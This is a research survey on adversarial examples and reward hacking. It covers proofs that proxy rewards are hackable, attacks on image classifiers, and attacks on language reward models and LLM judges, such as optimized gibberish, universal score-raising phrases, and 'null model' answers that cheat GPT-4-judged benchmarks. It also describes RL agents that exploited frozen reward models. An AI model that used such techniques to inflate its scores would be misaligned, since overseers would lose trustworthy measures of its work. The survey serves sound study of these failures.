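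*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) treats real data as a surface inside a space with many more dimensions. A classifier can be right everywhere on the surface and wrong just off it, and the more dimensions the space has beyond those of the surface, the more directions lead to such errors. A reward model trained on human comparisons of ordinary text can likewise make errors on text unlike what it was trained on.

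If a reward model's errors were independent draws from a normal distribution, the largest of N errors would be about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. In the tasks of Ziegler and colleagues, that is 4.5 for the 20,000 training texts and 23 for the 10^113 possible continuations, so the top-scoring text would almost certainly rank first because of error. Real errors are not independent, because a network scores similar texts similarly. This can make the largest error much smaller, but it can also lead the network to overrate a whole family of similar texts, which a policy finds more easily than a single text.

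### When a proxy reward cannot be gamed

Joar Skalse and colleagues called a proxy reward hackable if some available change of policy raises the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward, and unhackable otherwise. They proved in 2022 that when a policy can adjust its probabilities freely, even if only by tiny amounts, a proxy is unhackable if and only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is trivial, meaning that it rates every policy the same.

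The condition is much stricter than ranking all answers correctly. Suppose three answers have true values of 0, 1 and 3, and the proxy scores them 0, 2 and 3, which preserves their order. A policy that gives the first and third answers half the time each has an average of 1.5 for both proxy and true reward. Switching to a policy that always gives the second answer raises the average proxy reward to 2 but lowers the average true reward to 1.

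The proof uses the fact that a policy's average reward is a sum of the answers' scores, weighted by the policy's probabilities. For a single prompt, moving a little probability from one answer to another changes the average proxy reward and the average true reward, each in proportion to the difference between the two answers' scores under that reward. If no combination of such moves shifts the two averages in opposite directions, and neither reward is constant, then every difference in proxy score must be the same positive multiple of the difference in true score. The proxy can then differ from the true reward only by a positive scale factor and an added constant, and no reward model fitted to noisy choices will be that accurate.

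Training on a hackable proxy may still produce a good policy. In the example, a policy that maximizes the proxy always gives the third answer, which is also the best one. The theorem proves only that a harmful step exists among the possible policies, not that training takes it, that the loss is large or that the final policy is bad. It also applies to hand-written proxies, which are hackable if their values are slightly wrong. A KL penalty does not make a proxy unhackable, because a policy kept close to the reference model can still change slightly in every direction.

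The result is different if developers choose from a finite list of policies, such as ten finished models. Skalse and colleagues proved that if at least two policies on the list behave differently, there is an unhackable proxy that is not trivial and does not rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. For example, the proxy might rate two policies as equal when the true reward ranks one higher.

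### A learned score with no high-scoring errors

Mathematically, a learned objective need not give a high score to any bad input. For example, an objective could store 20,000 texts with correct labels and give every other text the lowest possible score. This score comes from data, and no bad text outside the data can get a high score. But the objective is nearly useless, because it scores an excellent new answer the same as gibberish, and a policy trained on it could do no better than repeat the best stored text.

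A less extreme version gives some credit to texts that resemble good examples. Let qᵢ be the correct quality of labelled example xᵢ, and let L be the most that true quality can change per unit of distance between texts. Then define

s(x) = the largest value of qᵢ − L × distance(x, xᵢ) over all the labelled examples.

If an example has quality 5 and L is 1, a text at distance 2 from it gets a score of at least 3. Its true quality must also be at least 3, because quality can fall by at most L per unit of distance. The same reasoning holds for every text, so the score never exceeds true quality. A policy that maximizes the score therefore produces a text at least as good as the best labelled example.

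The score can never place a new text above the best labelled one, so a policy gets no extra reward for improving on the examples. The guarantee also requires correct labels and a measure of distance under which quality changes slowly. Counting changed words does not work for text, because adding "not" to a correct answer can make it wrong. L then has to be very large, and the score of any text that is not in the data collapses. A learned measure of similarity might keep L small, but it would have errors. A bad text that it wrongly placed next to an excellent example would get a high score, and a search for high scores would favour such texts.

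Shafahi and colleagues described a related way to avoid the limits in their theorems by letting a classifier answer "don't know" instead of labelling every image. They noted that an attacker could still do damage by altering ordinary images so that the classifier answers "don't know". Training does not push a policy toward such outputs if "don't know" means a low reward, so the danger is instead that a bad output is mistaken for a familiar one.

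Some methods train a score to be conservative by lowering it on unfamiliar inputs. They approximate the counterexample but still give credit to some new outputs. To recognize unfamiliar text or images, they usually need another learned function, so an adversarial input must be rated familiar as well as good. This may make such inputs rarer and harder for a policy to reach, but unlike the counterexample, it doesn't rule them out.

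## Attacks and defences on image classifiers

The theorems leave a wide gap between the errors that must exist and those that trained networks make. Experiments on image classifiers fill part of this gap, because researchers have attacked and defended these networks since 2013 and now measure the results with standard tests.

### The discovery and the gradient attack

Szegedy and colleagues made every network they studied misclassify every picture they tried by altering the picture. In one demonstration, AlexNet, then a leading classifier of photographs, labelled every picture in an altered set "ostrich". The average change across 64 examples was about 0.65% of the brightness range.

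An attacker can fool a network without having access to it. Changes computed against one small digit classifier made a second classifier, with fewer units, misclassify 20.3% of the altered digits. Random noise about one and a half times as large caused no errors in the second classifier. Changes also carried over between networks trained on entirely different sets of digits, so the errors are not just quirks of one training run.

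Most later attacks use a method called projected gradient descent. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, whereas the attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture to raise it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used the following version on CIFAR-10:

1. Add a small random change to the picture.
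2. Compute the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability.
3. Compute the gradient, which shows for each of the picture's 3,072 values whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the loss.
4. Move every value by 2/255 of the brightness range in the direction that raises the loss.
5. If a value is now more than 8/255 from the original, move it back to that limit.
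6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there have been ten rounds.

A value can reach the limit in four or five rounds, and the remaining rounds let the attack change direction as the gradient changes. The earlier attack by Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single full-size step.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started the attack from 100,000 random points around individual pictures. For each picture, the final losses were close together, which suggested that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. The result did not rule out isolated points with a much higher loss.

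### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues also wrote attack and defence as one problem:

minimize over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for a picture, y for its correct label, δ for the attacker's change, ε for the limit on that change and L for the loss. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. In practice, the developer attacks the current network on each batch of pictures, then adjusts the weights so that the altered pictures get their correct labels. The developer attacks the adjusted network on the next batch, so the training keeps up as the network's weaknesses change. With ten attack steps, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as usual.

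If the highest loss that any allowed change could cause were close to zero for every possible picture, no allowed change could fool the network. But a gradient search may miss the true maximum, and a low loss on training pictures does not guarantee a low loss on new ones. Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper limit on a network's real robustness. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network classified 46% of test pictures correctly under their strongest attacks, and their best network for handwritten digits classified 89% correctly. On both tasks, robustness required much larger networks than ordinary accuracy did.

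### How adapted attacks broke published defences

Researchers proposed many defences that needed less computation, but a large share failed once someone designed an attack for them. Defensive distillation, one of the best known, trained a network on another network's output probabilities, which left an attacker with almost no gradient to follow. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke it in 2016 with a different loss. A year later they bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial images.

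*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference and found that seven relied on hiding the gradient. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before classifying the picture. A tiny change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. The attacker can still round as usual when computing the loss but ignore the rounding when computing the gradient. If a defence alters the picture at random instead, the attacker can average the gradient over many random alterations. Hiding the gradient did not remove the classifier's errors, but only made them harder to find with the standard method.

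Developers then began testing their defences against attacks adapted to them, but in 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues circumvented 13 published defences whose developers had tried to do this. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a learned function has no large errors, unless the attacker knew how the function worked and adapted the search to it.

### Robustness in 2026

RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers, now tests entries with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 RobustBench models, the newest from 2024, with classifiers trained only for ordinary accuracy. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the survey uses a method called MeanSparse, whose developers also reported a robustness record of 62.12% on ImageNet in 2024.

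| Data set and allowed change per pixel value | Highest accuracy under attack | Ordinary accuracy of robust models | Best ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories), 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% (the most robust model) | 99.5% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories), 4/255 | 62.12% | 77.94% (average of the ten most robust) | 91.0% |

The ImageNet figures are for changes half as large, so the two rows do not show which task is harder. Some of the loss in ordinary accuracy comes from differences in network design. When Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design, the average loss was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

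Image classifiers have become more robust since 2017, but the gains have taken large amounts of data and computation. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million artificial images, and fitted formulas that predict robustness from the size of the network and the amount and quality of the data. They used these formulas to train a network on 500 million images. Its accuracy was 93.68% on unaltered images and 73.71% under attack, about three percentage points above the previous record for accuracy under attack.

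The same formulas predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as the paper's best network needed. That would occupy 25,000 leading chips of 2024 for about 3,000 years. This is an extrapolation over many orders of magnitude for one type of network, so a better training method could make it obsolete. But it suggests that developers can't close the gap just by spending more on the existing training method.

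### Pictures that also fool people

Part of the remaining gap may come from altered pictures that people also misclassify. Three members of Bartoldson's team correctly classified, on average, about 64% of the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled their best network. If people would classify all the other test pictures correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit for networks.

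The team judged 727 of the pictures invalid because neither the people nor GPT-4, which also took the test, could reliably find the labelled object. Some had become ambiguous. Another 39% of the invalid pictures seemed to show a different object, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. It is unfair to count these as the network's errors, because the attack has changed what the picture shows. Without the invalid pictures, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49% and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%, which still leaves a gap of 17 points. The estimate for people is rough, since it rests on three researchers and on pictures designed to fool a network rather than a person.

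Earlier experiments had found similar overlaps. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, attacks on ordinary networks fooled people only when they had little time to look, while attacks on robust networks could fool people who had longer. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes a study in which people agreed with machines' labels for adversarial images far more often than chance would predict. Some adversarial changes contain shapes hidden by noise. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that averaging the changes computed against several networks revealed the outline of a frog.

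### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

The overlap with human perception suggests that the changes may carry real information about the categories. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested this with an unusual training set:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on correctly labelled pictures.
2. They chose a wrong category for each training picture, either at random or by a fixed rule that always moved to the next category on the list.
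3. They altered the picture slightly until the classifier assigned it to the wrong category. On CIFAR-10 the total length of the change was at most 0.5, which is about 2.3/255 per value if spread evenly.
4. They labelled the altered picture with the wrong category. To a person, the result looked like an ordinary picture of a cat labelled "deer".
5. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures alone, then tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

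| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures (nine broad categories) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, next category's label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%. Under the fixed rule, a network that learned only from visible shapes would do worse, because it would learn to label every cat as a deer. The network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something about real deer from the small changes to pictures of cats. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that ordinary pictures contain patterns that predict the category well but can be reversed by a small change. They called these patterns non-robust features. Training a classifier only for accuracy does not discourage it from using them.

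In a second experiment, the researchers rebuilt the training pictures to keep only the patterns that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on the rebuilt pictures produced a classifier that got about 48% of test pictures right under attacks of length 0.25, compared with 4.5% after training on the original pictures. The training method was the same in both cases, so the data contributed to the vulnerability.

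As in Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task, more data of the same kind would not help, because these patterns do predict the label. A reward model could learn similar patterns from human choices.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several published replies, Goh (2019) tested whether the changes had also slightly strengthened visible patterns. A simple classifier restricted to robust patterns scored 23.5% after training on the randomly labelled set, so visible patterns explain part of that result. It scored only 6.81% after training on the set with the fixed rule, which makes the 43.7% the stronger evidence.

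Wallace's *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019) showed that this kind of learning doesn't require the changes. He trained a network briefly, collected the 18,768 training pictures it got wrong, and trained a new network on the unaltered pictures, using the first network's wrong answers as labels. The new network scored 49.7% on the ordinary test. Wallace's explanation is that the second network partly copies the first, because the labels carry information about it. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that copying takes place but argued that it would help on real pictures only if the copied patterns were useful there.

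Nakkiran (2019) made the most important qualification in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He searched for changes to images that would fool one network but not ten others trained on the same task. These changes fooled the target network 98.6% of the time and a newly trained network 0.8%. When he repeated the fixed-rule experiment with them, the new network learned the visible but wrong rule and scored 2.5% on correct labels. Some adversarial examples therefore come from useful patterns and others from accidents of a single network. Engstrom and colleagues agreed, and said they had not meant to claim that useful patterns were the only cause.

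Nakkiran also showed how noisy labels can create such accidents. He trained a network to tell all-black pictures from all-white ones, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. The network was still robust after one pass through the data. Once it had fitted nearly every label, including the wrong ones, changes of 0.01 flipped almost all of its classifications of new pictures. Reward models learn from human choices that are much noisier than these labels, so fitting those choices too closely may have a similar effect.

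In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned how real the useful patterns are. They built sets of small photographs that contained only non-robust patterns. Networks that learned from labels reached 64.5% of their normal accuracy on such a set, while networks trained without labels, by matching altered copies of the same picture, reached only 7.4%. With robust patterns, the figures were 88.0% and 77.5%. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust patterns are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. They also found that the robustness gained from rebuilt pictures was limited under stronger attacks. Both results weaken the case that these patterns are features of the world. But a reward model also learns from labels, so such a shortcut could still mislead it.

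### Optimizing an image without a limit

In image research, the closest counterpart of a policy is a search that can produce any image. Nguyen and colleagues ran such searches in 2014 and produced static and abstract patterns that ordinary classifiers labelled confidently. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, ran a similar test on 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers of varying robustness. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until the classifier was more than 90% confident in a chosen category.

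For an ordinary classifier, all the resulting images looked like noise. They varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 directions, whereas real pictures of one category varied in only about 10 by the same measure. So the classifier gave high confidence to a vast space of strange images, not just a few.

The problem also affects models without fixed categories, such as CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a caption. For a simple caption, CLIP gives real photographs about 0.3 and random noise about 0.25. Salvatore and colleagues optimized images until they scored 0.6, and these still looked like noise. This closely matches what the argument about rewards predicts, because bad inputs scored about twice as high as typical good ones.

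In 2019 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues maximized the category scores of an adversarially trained classifier and got recognizable objects, good enough to use the classifier as an image generator. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) also lists more understandable changes to images as a known effect of adversarial training. This is encouraging because the training covered only small changes to real pictures, yet it improved the results of a search that made much larger ones.

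Santurkar's team made the search easier, however, by starting from blurry random images that already had the typical colours and layout of the category, and by keeping the search within a set distance of them. Salvatore and colleagues started from pure noise and found much less improvement. With a classifier that had 71.07% accuracy under attack, the search produced recognizable horses, dogs and deer, but most other categories still gave noise. With a classifier at 60.04%, only dogs and horses were recognizable, and at 43.21% nothing was. The images from the most robust networks still varied in about 250 directions.

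Developers can therefore reduce the flaw, even against attacks not used in training, but they have not removed it. Which experiment is the better guide to a policy depends on where the policy starts. A language model starts from fluent text, and a KL penalty usually keeps it nearby. This is more like starting from Santurkar's blurry images than from noise. Long training with a weak penalty would make Salvatore's results more relevant.

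Go provides a test of whether more capable systems become robust without special training. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. The adversary won more than 97% of its games, although it played poorly by normal standards. It won mainly by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, which KataGo failed to defend until it was too late. Human experts learned the trick and beat the program without a computer's help. A follow-up study in 2024 tested three defences, including repeated adversarial training and a different network design, and newly trained adversaries beat all of them, mostly with variations of the same trick. KataGo was superhuman against normal opponents but had a serious weakness that normal play rarely exposed. However, the adversary needed a great deal of practice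 against the fixed copy to find that weakness, and results from Go alone can't show how capability and robustness are related in general.

### From images to rewards

The image results are strong evidence that ordinary test accuracy is a poor predictor of how a learned function performs on optimized inputs. One classifier from Ilyas and colleagues got 95% of normal test images right and none under attack. A reward model that agrees with people on 95% of new comparisons could be just as unreliable on answers that a search selected for their high scores.

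Attacks on image classifiers are weaker evidence about what a policy would find. Attackers usually know the classifier's gradient for the picture they are altering, while reinforcement learning normally gives the policy only a score for each answer it has tried. This difference in access matters even for images. The CIFAR-10 network that classified 46% of pictures correctly against attackers with full access classified 64% correctly against attackers who had to work from other networks.

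Most image experiments, like the theorems, count any wrong label as a failure, such as when a classifier labels an altered cat "deer". These failures do not show that bad inputs outscore good ones, although the noise that outscored photographs on CLIP does. Accuracy under attack also does not measure harm, because a harmless confusion between two breeds of dog counts the same as a missed stop sign.

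Image attackers can simply follow the gradient because pixel values can change by small amounts, such as 2/255. Text attackers have to replace whole tokens, so attacks on language reward models need other search methods, and their success rates have to be measured separately.

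## Direct attacks on language reward models

Reinforcement learning can search text without a gradient from the reward model, because it needs only a score for each attempt. Zhang and colleagues used it to find gibberish that outscored GPT-5's answers. Their main target, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models.

### Training a policy to produce gibberish

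A chat model hardly ever writes gibberish, so the researchers put a fixed conversion between the policy and the reward model. Each round of the attack had four steps:

1. The policy, a chat model with about 8 billion parameters, wrote eight answers to each prompt.
2. The conversion replaced the tokens with others, always by the same rule, which turned the answers into meaningless strings.
3. The reward model scored each string as an answer to the original prompt.
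4. The training algorithm updated the probabilities of the policy's original tokens in the usual way, using the scores of the converted versions.

The researchers trained the policy on 10,000 prompts from real conversations, with no KL penalty, and tried two conversions. One shuffled the vocabulary at random, and the other paired a policy with a reward model that had a different vocabulary. Language models store each token as a number, so reading one model's numbers with the other model's vocabulary gives unrelated tokens.

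For the test, they used 100 other prompts and compared each string's score with the score of GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. They repeated the experiment on a second reward model from the same series, built on Qwen3-8B.

| Text | Average score, Llama-based model | Beat GPT-5's answer | Average score, Qwen-based model | Beat GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
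| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Gibberish, mismatched vocabularies | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Gibberish, shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The attack produced scraps of several languages mixed with programming terms such as "BrowserAnimationModule". The Llama-based reward model scored this text 43.75 and GPT-5's story 30.63. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of 13.12 means people would choose GPT-5's story only about twice in a million comparisons.

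This is the clearest evidence so far for premise 2, that some bad inputs score higher than good ones. But both targets come from one series, so reward models trained in other ways might do better or worse.

### Rare patterns, not strange text in general

The patterns that score highly on the reward models are rare, and it took optimization to find them. Random tokens scored far below GPT-5's answers, so strange text alone did not earn high scores. Before training, strings from the policy with the shuffled vocabulary averaged −18.15 on the Llama-based model, even lower than random tokens, and only 1.125% of them outscored GPT-5's answers. The shuffle stayed the same throughout, so the whole 62-point rise came from training.

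A developer who checked this reward model on random text would therefore have been falsely reassured. The check used 800 random strings, and 800 failures only rule out success rates above about 0.4%. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there are roughly 10^10,460 strings of 2,048 tokens, so even a success rate far below 0.4% could leave an enormous number of successful strings.

The high scores also depended on length. Zhang and colleagues truncated some of the gibberish from the setup with mismatched vocabularies and the Llama-based model, then scored the shortened strings. The shortest had negative scores on average, and the average stayed below GPT-5's at every length up to 1,792 tokens. The last 256 tokens then raised it from about 7 to more than 30. One likely reason is that training rewarded only complete strings, so the earlier parts did not have to score well by themselves.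 In this attack, at least, the policy had not found a few words that raise the score of any answer.

For very short answers, researchers can check every possibility. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, scored "LOVE" highest, and "felicity", "wonder" and "HOPE" were also near the top. So a complete search of a small space can find good answers, which favors the argument's critics. But a one-token answer can't contain the long combinations that the gibberish attack exploited.

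Christian and colleagues also found that the rankings differed greatly between models, even between models from the same developer. Common tokens tended to score too high, and words for some groups of people, such as "Jews" and "Black people", too low. These scoring biases are systematic, because they affect ordinary words.

### Whether an ordinary policy would get there

The conversion removed the main obstacle that a policy faces in normal training. The attacking policy could produce gibberish by writing text it was likely to generate, whereas an ordinary policy would have to write the gibberish itself. Even if an ordinary policy gave each token of a 2,048-token string a probability of one in 1,000, the chance of sampling the whole string would be one in 10^6,144. The policy could learn to produce the string only gradually, through intermediate texts that each scored better than the last.

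Such a path may be hard to find, since truncated versions of the gibberish scored worse than good answers. An ordinary policy also starts from fluent answers that already score well, so most steps toward gibberish would lower its reward. The shuffled policy started at a reward of −18.15, which left little room for its reward to fall.

However, both conversions worked on both reward models, even though each limited the search to a different kind of text. High-scoring gibberish therefore seems to be widespread, which gives a long, unrestrained training run more chances to find some. Zhang and colleagues compared their attack with random tokens and with GPT-5, but not with the same policy trained without the conversion, a comparison that would have tested reachability directly.

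Other attacks have kept to text that a language model might plausibly write. Bukharin and colleagues trained attackers without any conversion against three leading reward models, the largest with 340 billion parameters, and used the attacks to retrain reward models. But they rewarded the attackers for finding answers on which two reward models disagreed, which normal training does not do.

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, restricted their search even more. They attacked judge models that are given a question, a reference answer and a proposed solution, and output "yes" or "no" for whether the solution is correct. They took the continuations of up to seven tokens to which the judge model itself assigned the highest probability, and kept those that changed a "no" to a "yes". Perplexity is low when a language model assigns a text high probability. Their strings had perplexities between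 1 and 100, compared with a million or more for strings from gradient-based attacks.

When a string replaced the whole solution, more than 90% of the questions had at least one string that fooled the judge, for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and data set. But each set of strings could contain hundreds, and the median string fooled a judge on only about 30% of questions. Success rates also fell sharply when the researchers added the strings to the end of a wrong solution, which is closer to what a policy would write. The average success rate was then 58.1% for the most vulnerable judge, 27.5% for a small Llama model, at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges, and zero for two judges that their developers had trained specially for this task.

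The flaw also affected a 70-billion-parameter reward model that scores answers from 1 to 5 instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. Strings that Li and colleagues found with a 3-billion-parameter model raised the share of bad answers it scored 4 or higher from 37.7% to 80.9%. These results bring the attacks closer to what could happen in training, although a given policy would not always produce text to which a judge model assigns high probability.

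### Phrases that raise any score

An attack is more useful if the same phrase works on every answer. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, searched for such phrases using FlanT5-xl, a 3-billion-parameter judge model. They tried adding English words to the end of a few dozen sample texts, kept the word that raised the average score most, then repeated the search for the next word. A four-word phrase raised the average score on new texts to nearly the maximum of 5.

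| Text and method | Without the phrase | With the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, score from 1 to 5 | 3.73 | 4.74 |
| Dialogue replies, score from 1 to 5 | 2.93 | 4.63 |
| Summaries, chance of winning a comparison | 50% | 51.3% |
| Dialogue replies, chance of winning a comparison | 50% | 53.9% |

The phrases barely worked when the judge compared two texts. Raina and colleagues suggest that this is because the phrase then has to beat whichever text it is compared with. For summaries, part of the difference may simply be that FlanT5-xl's separate scores agreed poorly with human ratings (a rank correlation of 0.25, where 1 is perfect), while its comparisons agreed much better (0.55). But comparisons also resisted the phrases far better on dialogue replies, where the two methods agreed with people about equally well. Reward models may not share this protection, because they score each answer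 separately.

The phrases also raised scores from larger judges, including GPT-3.5, though less reliably. They transferred best when the judges rated how well a reply continued a conversation, but results on summaries were mixed.

The phrases were odd enough that Raina and colleagues could detect them with a simple check, which flagged any text whose perplexity was above a threshold. For one four-word phrase, this caught 85% of the attacked texts, and 79% of the flagged texts were attacks. A KL penalty similarly penalizes improbable text, so a policy would reach such a phrase only if the extra score exceeded the penalty.

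### Null models

In an extreme case of this, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) entered "null models", programs that give the same answer to every question, in public benchmarks judged by GPT-4 (*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*). A human judge would not prefer such an answer, since it has nothing to do with the question.

The researchers first tried answers that praised themselves or asked for a high rating, and these won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 instructions. A structured answer did far better. It imitated the layout of the form that the judge was reading, so the judge treated its fake contents as the real answers. The researchers then improved this answer with a random search, which they ran on other instructions because they assumed that those in the benchmark were secret.

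| Benchmark | Structured answer | After the search | Best verified model at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate adjusted for length | 76.8% | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 67.2% | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Search mattered even more with other judges. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the judge, it raised the structured answer's adjusted win rate from 2.9% to 95.4%. Keeping the exact wording of the form secret did not help much, since answers that Zheng and colleagues optimized on rewritten forms still achieved 92.1% on the official one. A perplexity filter also failed to catch the structured answer, although Raina and colleagues had moderate success using one to catch short phrases.

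These answers are adversarial inputs, since they are worthless but outscore the best models' answers. But they exploit the format used to compare answers rather than how the judge assesses quality, and a reward model that reads one answer at a time doesn't use that format. An ordinary policy is also unlikely to produce such an answer by chance. Zheng and colleagues designed the structure by hand, and an optimized string without it did not work on GPT-4.

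### Rewording and changes of style

Much milder changes can also mislead reward models. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) edited questions and answers from the original RewardBench in 28 ways that should not affect which of two answers is better, such as paraphrasing sentences, adding typos and renaming variables in code. It then tested whether ten leading reward models still preferred the better answer.

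Accuracy fell for every type of model, in some cases to below 50%, which is worse than guessing. In the mathematics questions, the better answer had always shown its result in a box and the worse one under a heading. Swapping the two formats cut one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so part of its original accuracy had come from the formatting. Among the seven models that give numerical scores, the most accurate one lost its lead under 18 of the 28 edits.

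Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. On difficult chat questions, edits then lowered accuracy by an average of 8.7 percentage points, down from 16.6. The training also helped against edits that were not paraphrases. Accuracy on the unedited questions fell from 70.6% to 66.4%. Image classifiers trained to be robust also lose accuracy on unaltered images.

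These tests reveal errors close to ordinary text, but each compares only two answers, so it can't show that a bad answer outscores every good one. *HARVE* (2026) introduces a test that targets reward hacking more directly, using 1,203 pairs that each match a good answer with a hacked one. Eight reward models did very badly on some of its 13 kinds of hacking.

Fixed tests can also miss weaknesses that a search would find. In *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026), which tested a model that chooses between set options, standard manipulations never changed a correct answer in 10,240 trials. A search then found one short phrase per data set that changed the model's answers for 43% of new documents.

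*Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) combined search with harmless-looking edits. The program had 25 attempts to raise an answer's score by changing its style, such as length or tone, while keeping its meaning. It used the scores to choose which of eight edits to try next. Across five judge models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3-mini, it raised scores by an average of 1.3 to 2.0 points on a nine-point scale. A null-model attack on the same judges gained 0.4 to 1.1 points.

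All five judges gave higher scores to longer answers and to answers with italics, but special characters raised scores from two judges and lowered scores from two others. As a result, an answer optimized for one judge often did not get a high score from another.

The program's learning accounted for only part of the rise in scores. In a test on automated reviews of research papers, choosing edits at random raised one judge's average score from 5.67 to 7.31, and learning which edits to choose raised it to 7.63. For four of the five judges, random edits produced more than 80% of the gain. Part of that gain may be luck, as in the optimizer's curse, because the program kept the versions that happened to score highest.

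The edited answers kept their meaning, so they are evidence of systematic biases rather than of adversarial inputs. They do much less harm than gibberish would, but a policy could find them far more easily, since a few random changes to a normal answer are often enough to produce one.

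## The first training runs against learned rewards and the KL penalty

Developers mainly need to know what ordinary training finds, which may differ from what a determined attack can find. The earliest evidence dates from 2017 to 2020, when researchers trained game-playing agents and language models against learned rewards and compared the learned scores with true game scores or people's judgments. The language experiments also introduced the KL penalty into training on human preferences.

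### Frozen reward models in games

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without access to the true reward. People compared one- or two-second video clips of the agent's behaviour. A reward model learned from their choices while the agent trained on the model's scores. People had to judge less than 1% of what the agent did.

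The researchers also tried collecting every comparison at the start of training. A program always picked the clip with the higher true reward, so the labels contained no mistakes, but the agents still did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept repeating a long volley. The early clips came from untrained agents, so they covered few of the situations that better agents later reached, and the reward model had learned only part of the true reward. This was a fairly mild failure, since returning every ball is part of good play.

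In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues found clearer cases of exploitation. They trained agents on nine games while updating the reward models with up to 6,800 comparisons. For each game, they then froze the reward model from the most successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better than the first ones in any game, even though having a fully trained reward model from the beginning should have made the task easier. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose dramatically during training while the true score collapsed.

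To exploit the reward model, these agents had to play the game until it displayed a screen that the model overrated. Leike and colleagues described this obstacle for systems acting in the world, but it did not stop the agents in three of the nine games. Each frozen reward model had guided an earlier agent to success, so one good run did not show that the reward model was safe to optimize again.

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. When comparisons continued during training, scores sometimes dropped temporarily, especially with noisy labels.

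### Gibberish from a sentiment classifier

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language in 2019, using OpenAI's GPT-2 as the policy. In one experiment, they used a classifier of Amazon reviews to reward continuations of book passages. Without a KL penalty, the policy ended up writing gibberish. It continued all three passages in the published samples with the same words: "!! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The policy's average score was about 8, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability of being positive.

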